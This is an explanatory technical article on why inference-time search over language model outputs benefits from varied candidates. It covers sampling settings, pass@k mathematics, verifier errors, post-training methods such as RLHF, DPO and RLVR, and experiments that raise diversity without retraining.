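# Output Diversity in Language Models: Why Inference-Time Search Needs It and How Post-Training Can Reduce It

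## How language models are sampled, searched and post-trained

Output diversity is how much a language model's answers to the same prompt differ from each other. It matters most when people run a model many times on a hard problem and keep the best result, because a hundred attempts that share one mistake are little more useful than a single attempt. After the initial training on text, developers train models further so that their answers please people or pass automatic checks. Researchers have repeatedly measured less diversity after this post-training than before it.

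### From probabilities to text

A language model operates on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a complete output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the model defines a probability distribution over all the texts it could return. The probability of output y given prompt x is usually written π(y|x).

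The simplest way to generate text from the distribution is to draw one token at random according to its probability, append it, and repeat. Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024) note in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, a survey of inference-time methods, that this is mathematically the same as drawing a whole output from π(y|x). Two runs on the same prompt can therefore produce different texts. Greedy decoding instead takes the most probable token at every step, so in principle every run returns the same text.

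Two settings that most users of a model can adjust lie between these. Temperature, T, rescales the logits, the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities. The sampler divides each logit u by T, so that a token's probability becomes proportional to exp(u/T). A temperature of 1 leaves the distribution unchanged, a lower one sharpens it towards the most probable tokens, and a higher one flattens it. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced the other setting, top-p, also called nucleus sampling. At each step the sampler keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, discards the rest, and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1.

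Suppose a model has just produced "We prove this by" and gives three tokens all of the probability:

| Next token | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 2 | T = 1, top-p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| induction | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| contradiction | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| cases | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0 |

Top-p sampling exists because a model's vocabulary includes tens of thousands of tokens that each have a tiny probability but together come up often enough to derail a text. When Holtzman and colleagues sampled from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, without truncation, the output drifted into incoherence. When they searched for the most probable continuation instead, the output repeated itself. Raising the temperature to increase variety has a related drawback. It flattens the probabilities in the same way whether the model is choosing between two proof strategies or writing a closing bracket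 or a digit, where only one token is right.

### Searching over candidates

Inference-time search is any method that generates several outputs for one problem and then selects, combines or builds on them. Each complete output is called a candidate, and whatever judges the candidates is called the verifier. The methods differ mainly in how much they require of the verifier.

Repeated sampling is the simplest form of inference-time search. The user runs the model repeatedly on the same prompt, usually at a moderate or high temperature, until a candidate answer is correct. This requires a verifier to check each answer, such as unit tests for a program or a proof checker for a formal proof.

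*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) showed how much the benefit of repeated sampling depends on the verifier. The paper introduced OpenAI's Codex models and HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short programming problems. One of the models, Codex-S, solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample each. With 100 samples per problem, it solved 77.5% when unit tests were used to select a sample, but only 44.5% when the sample with the highest average log-probability per token under the model was selected. Both methods selected from the same kind of samples, so selecting by log-probability lost most of the gain from the extra sampling.

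Best-of-n generates a fixed number of candidates, n, and keeps the highest-scoring one. The verifier only has to rank candidates, so it can be a learned model, such as one trained to predict whether a solution is correct or a reward model trained to predict which answer people would prefer. A learned model makes scoring errors, and a larger n gives the search more chances to find a candidate that scores well without being good. Welleck and colleagues call this over-optimisation.

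Majority voting, also known as self-consistency, generates many candidates and returns the most frequent final answer. It does not need a verifier, but the answers must be short enough to compare, such as the number at the end of a mathematical solution. As the number of candidates grows, the most frequent answer converges to the one with the highest total probability under the model, so if that answer is wrong, generating more candidates does not fix the error. A weighted version adds up a verifier's scores for each answer instead of counting how often it appears.

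Tree search splits a solution into steps. From a partial solution, it generates several possible next steps, scores each, and continues from the most promising ones. Its verifier is a value function, which estimates whether a partial solution will lead to a successful one. This is harder than judging a finished answer. Tree search suits formal theorem proving because proofs divide naturally into steps and a checker can determine whether the finished proof is correct. However, it can require a lot of computation. AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system that used tree search, ran 1,600 simulations per move, and Welleck and colleagues point out that this many can be prohibitive with a large language model.

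Evolutionary search maintains a population of complete candidates over many rounds. In each round, it puts some of the better ones into the prompt, has the model modify or combine them, scores the results, and keeps the high scorers for the next round. It needs a graded score, such as a program's running time or the size of a mathematical construction, because a pass-or-fail check gives almost no information about incremental progress. It also needs a way to keep near-copies of the current best candidate from filling the population.

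### Counting successes: pass@k

The standard measure of what repeated sampling can achieve is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k candidates is correct. One could estimate it by generating k candidates per problem and noting whether any passed, but the result is noisy. Chen and colleagues generate a larger number n (200 in their experiments, for k up to 100), count the c candidates that are correct, and compute

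pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

for each problem, then average over problems. C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is therefore the share of all possible groups of k candidates that contain no correct one.

If c = 2 of n = 10 candidates are correct and k = 3, there are C(10, 3) = 120 groups of three, of which C(8, 3) = 56 contain only failures. The estimate is 1 − 56/120, or about 0.53. Computing 1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49 from the observed success rate of 0.2 is simpler, but Chen and colleagues show that this method is biased, and its estimates are too low on average.

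According to *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), the formula assumes that the n candidates are independent draws from the model's distribution for the same prompt, and that n is reasonably large relative to k. Independent candidates don't have to differ. A model that returned an identical program every time would satisfy the independence condition, and its pass@100 would equal its pass@1. Methods that build several candidates from shared intermediate notes can break independence even when the candidates look very different, so the estimate is less reliable for them.

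Pass@k also assumes a perfect verifier, one that always picks a correct candidate if any of the k is correct, so it is an upper bound on the success rate of best-of-n with any real scorer. Because one success among k is enough, the measure rewards variety. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100.

### From base model to released model

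A base model has learned only to predict text. Given a question, it may continue with an answer, a second question or the rest of a web forum thread, because each is a plausible continuation. Post-training is everything that developers do to the model afterwards, and an instruct model is a post-trained model released to follow instructions.

The classic recipe is that of Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, who turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into a model called InstructGPT. It has three steps:

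1. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the model learned to imitate them. This dataset held about 13,000 prompts.
2. Reward modelling. Contractors ranked several model outputs for the same prompt, over about 33,000 prompts, and a second model learned to predict their preferences as a single number, the reward.
3. Reinforcement learning. On about 31,000 further prompts, with no human labels, the SFT model produced outputs, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusted the model to raise the score.

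Steps two and three together are called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Contractors preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model, trained with RLHF, to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

The reward model usually rests on the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, in which the probability that a person prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ is σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)). Here r is the reward and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal rewards mean an even chance; a lead of one point means about 73%. With the reward in hand, the third step seeks the model π that achieves

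max over π of E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) )

Here, E is the average over prompts x from the training set and outputs y that π generates for them. π_ref is the reference model, a fixed copy of the model that training starts from, normally the SFT model. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over outputs drawn from π. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as π moves away from π_ref. β is a positive number that weights the KL penalty against the reward, so a larger β keeps π closer to π_ref. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2024) used β = 0.05.

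*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the KL penalty. The first is that it keeps the model close to the outputs on which the reward model is accurate. The second, which is contested, is that it is supposed to preserve diversity by preventing the model from collapsing onto a few high-reward answers.

Their own method, direct preference optimisation or DPO, pursues the same objective without a separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. It trains directly on a dataset of triples: a prompt x, the preferred answer y_w and the rejected answer y_l (w and l for winner and loser). The loss, which training drives down, is

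L = −E[ log σ( β log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) ) ]

E is now the average over the triples, and β, σ, π and π_ref are as before. Each ratio divides an answer's probability under the model in training by its probability at the start. Both ratios are therefore 1 at first, so the expression inside σ is 0 and the loss is log 2, about 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, with β = 0.1, the expression becomes 0.1 × log 4 = 0.139 and the loss falls to 0.626. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that the KL constraint enters implicitly, through the reference model in the two denominators.

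A more recent stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), replaces the learned reward with an automatic check of whether the final answer to a mathematics problem matches the known one, or whether a program passes its tests. RLVR thus trains the model with the same kind of verifier that search uses at inference time.

Current pipelines run these stages in sequence. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, study Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers released a checkpoint after every stage. One line, called Think, starts from a base model trained on about 6 trillion tokens. It goes through SFT on about 2.3 million worked solutions written by two other AI models, then DPO on about 200,000 preference pairs, then RLVR on about 105,000 prompts. The RLVR stage has no KL penalty, so its reward doesn't explicitly penalize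 the model for moving away from its starting point. Another line, RL-Zero, applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model and skips SFT and DPO. Compared with InstructGPT, the imitation data has grown more than a hundredfold and is now written mostly by models. Because post-training procedures differ, a finding about one stage of one pipeline may not apply to another.

### Measuring how much outputs differ

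Texts can differ in their words, meaning, claims or approach, and each kind of difference has its own measure. Each measure below takes a set of outputs and returns one number, which is higher when the outputs are more diverse.

Distinct n-grams measure diversity of wording. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens, and the basic measure divides the number of different n-grams in a set of outputs by the total number of n-grams. Longer texts repeat more n-grams, so the basic measure favours short outputs. The expectation-adjusted version, EAD, corrects for length by dividing by the number of different n-grams expected in the same amount of text drawn uniformly at random. Kirk and colleagues average EAD over n from 1 to 5.

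Embedding distance measures how much outputs differ in meaning. A sentence encoder, typically Sentence-BERT (SBERT), maps each output to a list of numbers, called its embedding, so that texts with similar meanings have embeddings that point in similar directions. The distance is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between pairs of embeddings. It is 0 when all the embeddings point in the same direction and around 1 when the outputs are unrelated.

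NLI diversity measures how much a model's outputs differ in what they claim. NLI stands for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. A classifier trained for this task compares pairs of outputs, and contradictions raise the score while entailments lower it. On the scale that Karouzos and colleagues use, a score above 1 means that contradictions outweigh entailments. A high score can come from a real range of positions or from a model that contradicts itself. The measure makes little sense for program code.

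The Vendi score uses pairwise similarities to measure the effective number of different outputs in a set of K. The similarities, here between SBERT embeddings, form a K × K matrix, which is divided by K. The score is the exponential of the entropy of the resulting matrix's eigenvalues. It is 1 when all outputs are identical and K when none resembles any other. Sixteen outputs that fall into two unrelated groups of eight identical texts have a score of 2. If the groups have twelve and four texts, the score is about 1.75, because the smaller group counts for less.

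Idea diversity comes closest to what a search for solutions needs. Wang, Cassano and colleagues (2024), in *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation*, define it for programs. A language model first describes each program in plain words, then judges for every pair whether the two implement a similar idea. The score is

D = 1 − (number of similar pairs) / (number of all pairs)

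which is the chance that two different programs picked at random from the set differ in idea. (The paper's prose says "similar", but its formula gives the opposite.) Five programs of which three share one idea and two share another have 3 + 1 = 4 similar pairs out of 10, so D = 0.6. The obvious risk is the judge, which in this case was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model of 2024: its idea of "similar" is built into every score.

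Why so many measures are necessary is easiest to see from two sets of answers to the question of how a town could cut traffic in its centre. The first set:

- Charge drivers a fee to enter the centre.
- Make motorists pay when they come into town.
- Put tolls on every street that leads downtown.

The second set:

- Charge drivers a fee to enter the centre.
- Give drivers a free bus to the centre.
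- Give drivers a cycle path to the centre.

Both sets contain 24 words. All 24 are different in the first set but only 13 are in the second, so the first scores much higher on a count of distinct words. But the first set contains one proposal worded three ways, while the second contains three proposals, so a judge comparing ideas would give the first D = 0 and the second D = 1. If road pricing turns out to be illegal in this town, all three answers in the first set fail. Measures of wording and meaning can also move in opposite directions in practice. Karouzos and colleagues found that in story-writing, post-training raised EAD but lowered embedding distance.

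Measured diversity also depends on which outputs are compared. Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 outputs for each of 500 inputs and computed every measure in two ways. For per-input diversity, which search on a single problem depends on, they scored the 16 outputs for each input as a set and averaged the scores over the inputs. For across-input diversity, they scored a set made up of one output from each input. A model that always gave the same answer to a given question, but a different answer to each question, would have no per-input diversity and plenty across inputs. If a model wrote about everything in one recognisable style, it could lose across-input diversity while its answers to any single question still varied.

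Finally, diversity scores depend on the sampling settings. Kirk and colleagues sampled at temperature 1, Wang and colleagues at 0.9 with top-p 0.95, and Karouzos and colleagues at 0.6 with top-p 0.95. Scores from different papers are therefore not on a common scale, even when the measure has the same name, and the reliable comparisons are between models sampled in the same way within one study.

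## The mathematical case that search needs varied candidates

### One problem, independent candidates

Suppose a model solves a particular problem with probability p each time someone runs it. One candidate fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent candidates all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.04, pass@10 is 34% and pass@100 is 98%. When p is small, about 0.7/p candidates give an even chance of at least one success, and about 3/p give a 95% chance.

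The formula contains no term for diversity. Suppose two models each solve a problem 10% of the time. When they fail, one always returns the same wrong program, and the other returns a new wrong program each time. Most of the measures in the previous section would rate the second model as far more diverse, but both have a pass@10 of 65% because failed candidates add nothing to pass@k.

This seems to conflict with an argument by Wang and colleagues. They imagine two models with the same entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over its possible outputs. One writes minor variations of a single program, while the other writes programs based on different ideas. They expect the second model to do much better under search. For a single problem, the formula supports them only if the extra ideas raise p. If the single idea is correct, the repetitive model does better. Their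 argument works over a set of problems, because a model with one idea per problem has p near 1 where the idea is right and near 0 where it is wrong, and extra attempts are wasted in both cases.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the idea determines the outcome. They chose 75 competitive-programming problems that GPT-4o-mini solved sometimes but not always. For each problem, the model wrote five solution sketches in plain language, then 25 programs from each sketch. The success rate for a given sketch tended towards either 0% or 100%, so writing more programs from a bad sketch rarely produced a correct one.

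### Success rates across many problems

A benchmark's pass@k score is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k over problems with different values of p. This curve is concave, meaning that it flattens as p rises. For k = 10, raising p from 0 to 0.1 adds 65 percentage points to a problem's pass@k, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 adds less than a tenth of a point.

On each problem, pass@k is a concave function of the model's chance of solving it in one attempt. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a concave function is never more than the function's value at the average, so among models with the same pass@1, pass@k is highest for a model that is equally likely to solve every problem. Moving the success rates apart, towards 0 and 1, lowers it. A model that solves each of two problems half the time has a pass@1 of 50% and a pass@10 of 99.9%. A model that always solves one and never solves the other has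 the same pass@1, but its pass@10 is still 50%.

Low diversity on individual problems produces this kind of spread. Suppose a model faces ten problems. On six of them, it gives the right answer with probability 0.6. On the other four, it gives the right answer with probability 0.2 and a particular wrong answer more often. Its pass@1 is 44% and its pass@10 is 96%. If further training makes the model always return its previously most common answer to each problem, it will solve the first six every time and the other four never. Its pass@1 then rises to 60% and its pass@10 falls to 60%, a loss that a developer measuring only pass@1 would miss.

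Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, turn the Jensen argument into a bound. They write the average failure rate as the "bias" and the variance of p over problems as the "variance", and prove that

average pass@k ≤ 1 − (bias² + variance)^(k/2)

The proof first uses Jensen's inequality to show that E[(1 − p)^k] ≥ (E[(1 − p)²])^(k/2) for k ≥ 2, then rewrites E[(1 − p)²] as the squared mean of 1 − p plus its variance. A model can therefore raise this upper bound by lowering either the mean or the variance of its failure probability, 1 − p.

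For k = 2 the two sides are equal, so at the same pass@1 a larger variance always means a lower pass@2. For larger k the expression is only an upper bound, and variance alone doesn't determine which model has the higher pass@k. For example, one model might solve 90% of problems with probability 0.5 and never solve the rest, while a second solves half with probability 0.2 and half with probability 0.7. Both have a pass@1 of 45%. The second has the larger variance and the lower pass@2 (63.5% against 67.5%), but its pass@20 is 99%, while the first model's cannot exceed 90%. With many candidates, pass@k depends mostly on how many problems have a success rate at or very near zero.

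An example in an appendix by Wang and colleagues shows that this effect can outweigh a large lead in pass@1. Model A solves three problems with probabilities 0.001, 0.7 and 0.9, and model B solves the same three with probabilities 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25. Averaging the formula over the three problems gives:

| k | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.4% | 13.3% |
| 5 | 66.8% | 46.6% |
| 10 | 67.0% | 66.5% |
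| 11 | 67.0% | 69.2% |
| 20 | 67.3% | 83.9% |
| 100 | 69.8% | 99.8% |
| 1,000 | 87.7% | 100.0% |

The curves cross between k = 10 and k = 11, although the paper puts the crossing at roughly 20. After five attempts, Model A has almost certainly solved the two easy problems, but it then barely improves because it needs 693 attempts for an even chance at the third. Model B overtakes Model A despite being worse on both easy problems.

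### Candidates chosen to differ

So far every candidate has been drawn independently. A search can also make its candidates depend on each other, and diversity then has a value that p doesn't measure.

Suppose there are ten possible ideas for solving a problem, exactly one works, and the model is equally likely to propose any of them. Ten independent draws include the right idea 65% of the time. They cover 6.5 different ideas on average, because some come up more than once. Reaching a 99% chance of including the right idea takes 44 draws. A search that tries each idea once always succeeds within ten attempts, while a search that picks one idea at random and implements it ten times succeeds 10% of the time.

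In all three searches, each candidate on its own has a 10% chance of being right, but a failure affects the next candidate's chance differently in each. The probability that every candidate fails is the probability that the first fails, times the probability that the second fails given that the first did, and so on. For independent draws, each factor is 9/10. For a search that repeats a single idea, the first factor is 9/10 and the rest are 1. For a search that never repeats an idea, each failure eliminates one idea, so the factors are 9/10, 8/9, 7/8 and so on down to 0. Each wrong answer in that search makes the next candidate more likely to be right, which doesn't happen with independent draws.

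Real models give some ideas a higher probability than others, and a search that forces variety can use attempts on ideas to which the model correctly gave a low probability. Wang and colleagues found that PlanSearch, their method of searching over written plans, often lowered pass@1 for this reason, although it raised pass@k. An ideal search would try the most probable answer first, then the next most probable, and so on, without repeats.

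Dang and colleagues estimate what that ideal would be worth for a small model trained on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems:

| Number of guesses | Ordinary sampling | Most probable distinct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57% | 76% |
| 4 | 67% | 83% |
| 8 | 76% | 90% |

Two guesses that had to differ did as well as eight ordinary samples. Tuning the temperature and using top-p or similar filters gave almost no improvement over ordinary sampling. The ideal method, which forces guesses to differ, is impractical as it stands because it requires knowing the model's full distribution over final answers, which takes many samples to estimate. It also compares answers rather than ideas, so two guesses can differ only because of an arithmetic slip. Even so, the gap between two guesses and eight samples gives a rough measure of how much independent sampling wastes on repeats.

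### Keeping the best score

Best-of-n with a graded score depends on the highest reward among the candidates. If the rewards follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected maximum of n independent draws is

μ + σ · e(n)

where e(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0 for one draw, 0.56 for two, 0.85 for three, 1.77 for sixteen and 2.51 for a hundred.

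A consistent model might produce answers with a mean reward of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, while a varied one has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The consistent model has the higher expected best reward with one sample and is slightly ahead with two (1.11 against 1.08). The varied model is ahead from three samples on, with an expected best reward of about 1.68 against 1.35 at n = 16 and 2.05 against 1.50 at n = 100.

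Because σ multiplies e(n), a larger σ makes each extra candidate more valuable. A model whose answers all score the same gains nothing from best-of-n. The spread must be in reward, so sixteen paraphrases of one mediocre answer are no better than one. Real rewards often have an upper limit and may not follow a normal distribution, so these figures illustrate the effect but don't predict its size.

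### Returning the commonest answer

Majority voting is an exception to the rule that wrong answers don't matter, because its result depends on how they are distributed. Suppose a model answers a problem correctly 40% of the time. If the other 60% of its answers are all the same wrong answer, the right answer wins a vote among 25 candidates only about 15% of the time. If the 60% is split equally among six wrong answers, the right answer wins more than 90% of the time. Pass@25 is practically 100% in both cases.

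Voting therefore works better when errors are scattered across different answers, and it fails when one wrong answer is more common than the right one. Added variety can cause this failure if it takes probability away from the right answer. Voting also gains nothing from a rare correct answer, whereas repeated sampling with a good verifier can exploit it. In the earlier example of ten problems, a vote over many candidates from the original model would solve the six problems on which the right answer was most common and miss the other four. The model that always returns its most common answer solves the same six with a single sample, so voting doesn't improve its results.

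*Diversity Explains Inference Scaling Laws* (Kamigaito, Deguchi and colleagues, 2024) analyses minimum Bayes risk decoding, which extends voting to outputs such as translations that rarely match exactly. The model generates candidates and a set of samples called pseudo-references. An automatic metric scores how similar each candidate is to each pseudo-reference, and the method returns the candidate with the highest average score. Majority voting is the special case where the metric gives 1 for identical final answers and 0 otherwise.

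Let s_j be the score that a candidate gets from pseudo-reference j, s̄ the average of those scores and h the score that a human judge would give. Then

(s̄ − h)² = average of (s_j − h)² − average of (s_j − s̄)²

Kamigaito and colleagues average this over the candidates and call the term with h "bias" and the subtracted term "diversity". At the same level of individual error, more disagreement among the pseudo-references makes the combined estimate better. Suppose a person would rate a translation at 0.6. If two pseudo-references both yield a score of 0.4, the average is 0.4 and the squared error is 0.04. If they yield 0.4 and 0.8, each score is still 0.2 away from the human rating, but the average is 0.6 and the error is zero.

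Raising diversity while holding individual error constant is hard. If two scores of 0.5 become 0.3 and 0.7, the average stays at 0.5. Diversity rises from 0 to 0.04 and bias rises from 0.01 to 0.05, so the final error doesn't change. Kamigaito and colleagues prove that the two quantities share a component, so raising diversity tends to raise bias, and that diversity must shrink to zero as bias does. They also define diversity over the scores, so two pseudo-references with very different wording add none if the metric gives them the same score.

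The second half of the analysis uses information theory and covers any rule that picks a winner from a set of samples. The chance of a wrong pick has upper and lower bounds that both fall as the samples carry more information about which candidate is best. That information is the sum of what each sample carries on its own, minus the overlap between samples, plus the overlap that remains once the best candidate is known. Kamigaito and colleagues conclude that taking more samples can reduce the total. This looks wrong, because the chain rule for mutual information implies that an additional sample can never reduce the information in the whole set. However, a duplicate adds nothing, and a poor selection rule can do worse with more candidates to choose from.

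Kamigaito and colleagues' result on diminishing returns is sounder. If the samples are independent given the best candidate, each new one adds no more information than it would have added to a smaller set. This agrees with the inference scaling laws observed in several studies, where performance improves more and more slowly as the number of samples grows. But any curve that flattens would agree with the theorem equally well, so the match does little to show that diversity is the cause. Their experiments on translation, summarisation and image captioning, with five sampling methods, gave results in line with the theory.

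### When the verifier makes mistakes

The argument for varied candidates is strongest when the verifier is perfect. Proof checkers are nearly perfect, but unit tests pass some wrong programs and reward models score some bad answers too highly.

Suppose a candidate is correct with probability p, is wrong but passes the tests with probability q, and otherwise fails them. A search that samples until something passes, up to k times, returns a correct answer with probability

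p/(p + q) · (1 − (1 − p − q)^k)

With p = 0.1 and q = 0.05, this probability is 10% for one attempt and 54% for ten, and it never exceeds 67% however large k is. More attempts raise the chance that something passes, but they don't change the share of passing candidates that are correct.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this ceiling on HumanEval. They used its original tests as the verifier and the much larger test suite from its extended version, HumanEval+, to judge whether programs were correct. In one typical false positive, a program meant to return the positive numbers in a list also converted decimals to whole numbers. The original tests missed this because they contained only whole numbers.

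Most models had at least 200 samples per problem. Weaker models had a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed the tests. Several models could not have matched a single sample from GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts, because a single GPT-4o sample was correct more often than their passing programs were. The models date from 2024 or earlier and the programming problems are now easy, but the ceiling of p/(p + q) doesn't depend on either.

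Stroebl and colleagues then counted a correct program as a gain of 1 and a false positive as a loss. With a loss of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted, even if computation was free. This limit comes from mixing problems of different difficulty. On a single problem, every further attempt is worth making if p exceeds 4q, and none is otherwise. But most problems in their data were either easy or very hard for a given model. The easy ones passed within a few attempts, so later passes came mostly from hard ones, where false positives were more common.

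A flawed verifier also reduces the benefit of trying different ideas. Return to the ten equally likely ideas, and suppose that the tests accept the right one and also one of the nine wrong ones. The search stops at the first candidate that passes. Its chances of returning the right idea within ten attempts are:

| Search | Perfect verifier | One wrong idea passes |
|---|---|---|
| One random idea, repeated | 10% | 10% |
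| Ten independent draws | 65% | 45% |
| Each idea once, in random order | 100% | 50% |

Avoiding repeats adds 35 percentage points with the perfect verifier but only 5 with the flawed one, because a search that covers every idea is certain to reach the incorrect one that passes the tests. Whether real methods for increasing diversity lose this much of their benefit would have to be tested, and Stroebl and colleagues did not test any.

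For best-of-n with a learned reward model, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, work out how the number of candidates, the model's range of answers and the verifier's errors interact. Their central quantity is coverage, which compares the model being sampled, π_ref, with an ideal model π* that gives good answers:

C = average of π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x), over answers y drawn from π*

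A lower C means better coverage. If π* always gives one answer, and π_ref gives that answer with probability 0.01, then C = 100. If π* instead splits evenly between two equally good answers, each with probability 0.01 under π_ref, then C = 50. In general, if the correct answers have total probability p under π_ref, and π* picks among them in the same proportions as π_ref, then C = 1/p. Coverage therefore extends the success rate from the first formula to answers that vary in quality by degree.

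Let ε² be the reward model's average squared error over the answers that π_ref produces. Huang and colleagues prove that the shortfall in true quality relative to π* is at most of the order of

C/n + ε√n

when rewards run from 0 to 1 and one ignores constants and a logarithmic factor. The C/n term falls with n, because a larger set of candidates is more likely to contain a good one. The ε√n term grows with n and is the cost of over-optimisation.

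For C = 10 and ε = 0.02, the sum is 0.34 at n = 50, falls to its minimum of 0.30 at n = 100, and rises to 0.43 at n = 400. With much poorer coverage, C = 100, the minimum is 0.65, at n of about 464. A model that seldom produces good answers needs more candidates, which expose the search to more of the verifier's mistakes. The formula is an upper bound, but Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the loss grows roughly as ε√n. In one of their experiments on GSM8K, accuracy first rose with n and then fell, while the reward model's score for the chosen answers kept rising.

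They propose a selection rule called InferenceTimePessimism that avoids the decline. It computes a threshold from the scores of a batch of candidates, then draws new candidates and accepts each with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the threshold. The highest-scoring candidate is no longer selected automatically, so a single overrated candidate does less harm. A separate setting controls how cautious the rule is, and if that setting is held fixed, the guaranteed quality doesn't fall as n grows.

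However, no selection rule can make up for poor coverage. Huang and colleagues prove that every method that samples and scores answers has cases where its shortfall is at least ¼ε√C. Coverage also differs from diversity. A model that always gave the best answer would have perfect coverage and no diversity, and a model can spread its probability widely over bad answers without covering anything useful. Diversity improves coverage when it moves probability towards good answers that the model would otherwise almost never produce.

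## Experiments that make candidates more varied without retraining

A developer who can't retrain a model can still change how it produces candidates. The easiest way is to raise the temperature. The developer can also have the model write different plans before it answers, or generate a large pool of answers and check the ones that differ most. These methods don't change the model's weights, so they can only bring out answers that the model already gives some probability.

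### What a higher temperature can recover

Moderate increases in temperature usually help when there are many attempts. Wang and colleagues tried temperatures from 0 to 1.2 for repeated sampling on programming problems, and pass@k improved as the temperature rose, though the gains seemed to level off near the top of the range. *CarBoN* (2025) reports a similar pattern for best-of-n, with the best temperature rising as the number of candidates grew.

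Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, explain why this stops working. They distinguish precision, the share of a model's outputs that are plausible under a reference distribution, from recall, the share of the reference distribution that the model covers. Random text scores well on many diversity measures but adds nothing to recall.

At most points in a text, only a few tokens are acceptable. Verine and colleagues used a strong model as a stand-in for the true distribution and estimated that in competitive programming, fewer than 0.1% of the vocabulary's tokens account for 90% of the probability. Raising the temperature moves probability from these few tokens to the many unacceptable ones, and the errors accumulate as the output gets longer.

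Suppose the correct token has a probability of 0.99 and 99 wrong tokens share the other 0.01. At a temperature of 1.2, the correct token's probability falls to 0.955. Over 100 such tokens, the chance of making no mistake drops from 37% to 1%. The problem is worse with real vocabularies, which are much larger, but top-p sampling reduces it.

Verine and colleagues tested this on the 165 test problems of CodeContests, a competitive-programming benchmark, with several of Meta's Llama 3.1 models at temperatures from 0.2 to 2. They used pass@1 for precision and pass@100 minus pass@1 for recall. As the temperature rose, recall increased little or not at all before it began to fall. This measure favours high temperatures, because it rises whenever pass@1 falls and pass@100 stays the same, so the lack of a clear gain is fairly strong evidence that raising the temperature does little for recall in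 these models.

In a toy task, Verine and colleagues trained a model to write pairs of two-digit numbers followed by their product modulo 97, using data in which some first digits were too rare. As the temperature increased, recall rose at first and then fell to zero. A higher temperature flattens the distribution, which restores the rare first digits because many first digits are acceptable, but it also adds errors to the products because each has only one correct value.

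Changing the sampling temperature can reverse some effects of post-training but not others. If post-training only multiplied every logit by the same number, sampling at a temperature equal to that number would restore the original distribution exactly. But if it made one way of starting a proof dominant and left everything else unchanged, a temperature high enough to undo that would also add mistakes elsewhere.

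### Mixing temperatures

Different problems might also need different temperatures. Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025) tested this in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, using four of Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They used five benchmarks covering mathematics, programming and reasoning about what characters in a story believe. For each question, they drew 1,024 samples at each of twelve temperatures from 0.1 to 1.2, plus one greedy answer. The combined samples solved 7.3 percentage points more problems on average than 1,024 samples at temperature 0.6.

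In most of that comparison, the mixture gets twelve times as many samples. Wu and colleagues ran one check with similar numbers of samples on both sides, using the 4-billion-parameter model on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. After they excluded correct answers reached through invalid reasoning, going from 1,024 to 13,312 samples at a single temperature solved no more problems. Mixing temperatures solved two more, a gain of 6.7 points.

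Chance may also explain why some problems appear easier to solve at a particular temperature. In one of their examples, the model solved an AIME problem in 2 of 1,024 attempts at a temperature of 0.7 and in none at 0.9. If the true success rate were 2 in 1,024 at both temperatures, all 1,024 attempts would still fail about 14% of the time.

Wu and colleagues also ran the 4-billion-parameter model in its thinking mode, where it writes out long reasoning before answering. They compared it with Polaris-4B-Preview, a version of the same model trained further with reinforcement learning. Drawing more samples at one temperature narrowed the gap between the two models but did not close it. When samples from temperatures between 0 and 1.4 were combined, the original model matched Polaris, and each model failed on three of the 30 AIME problems.

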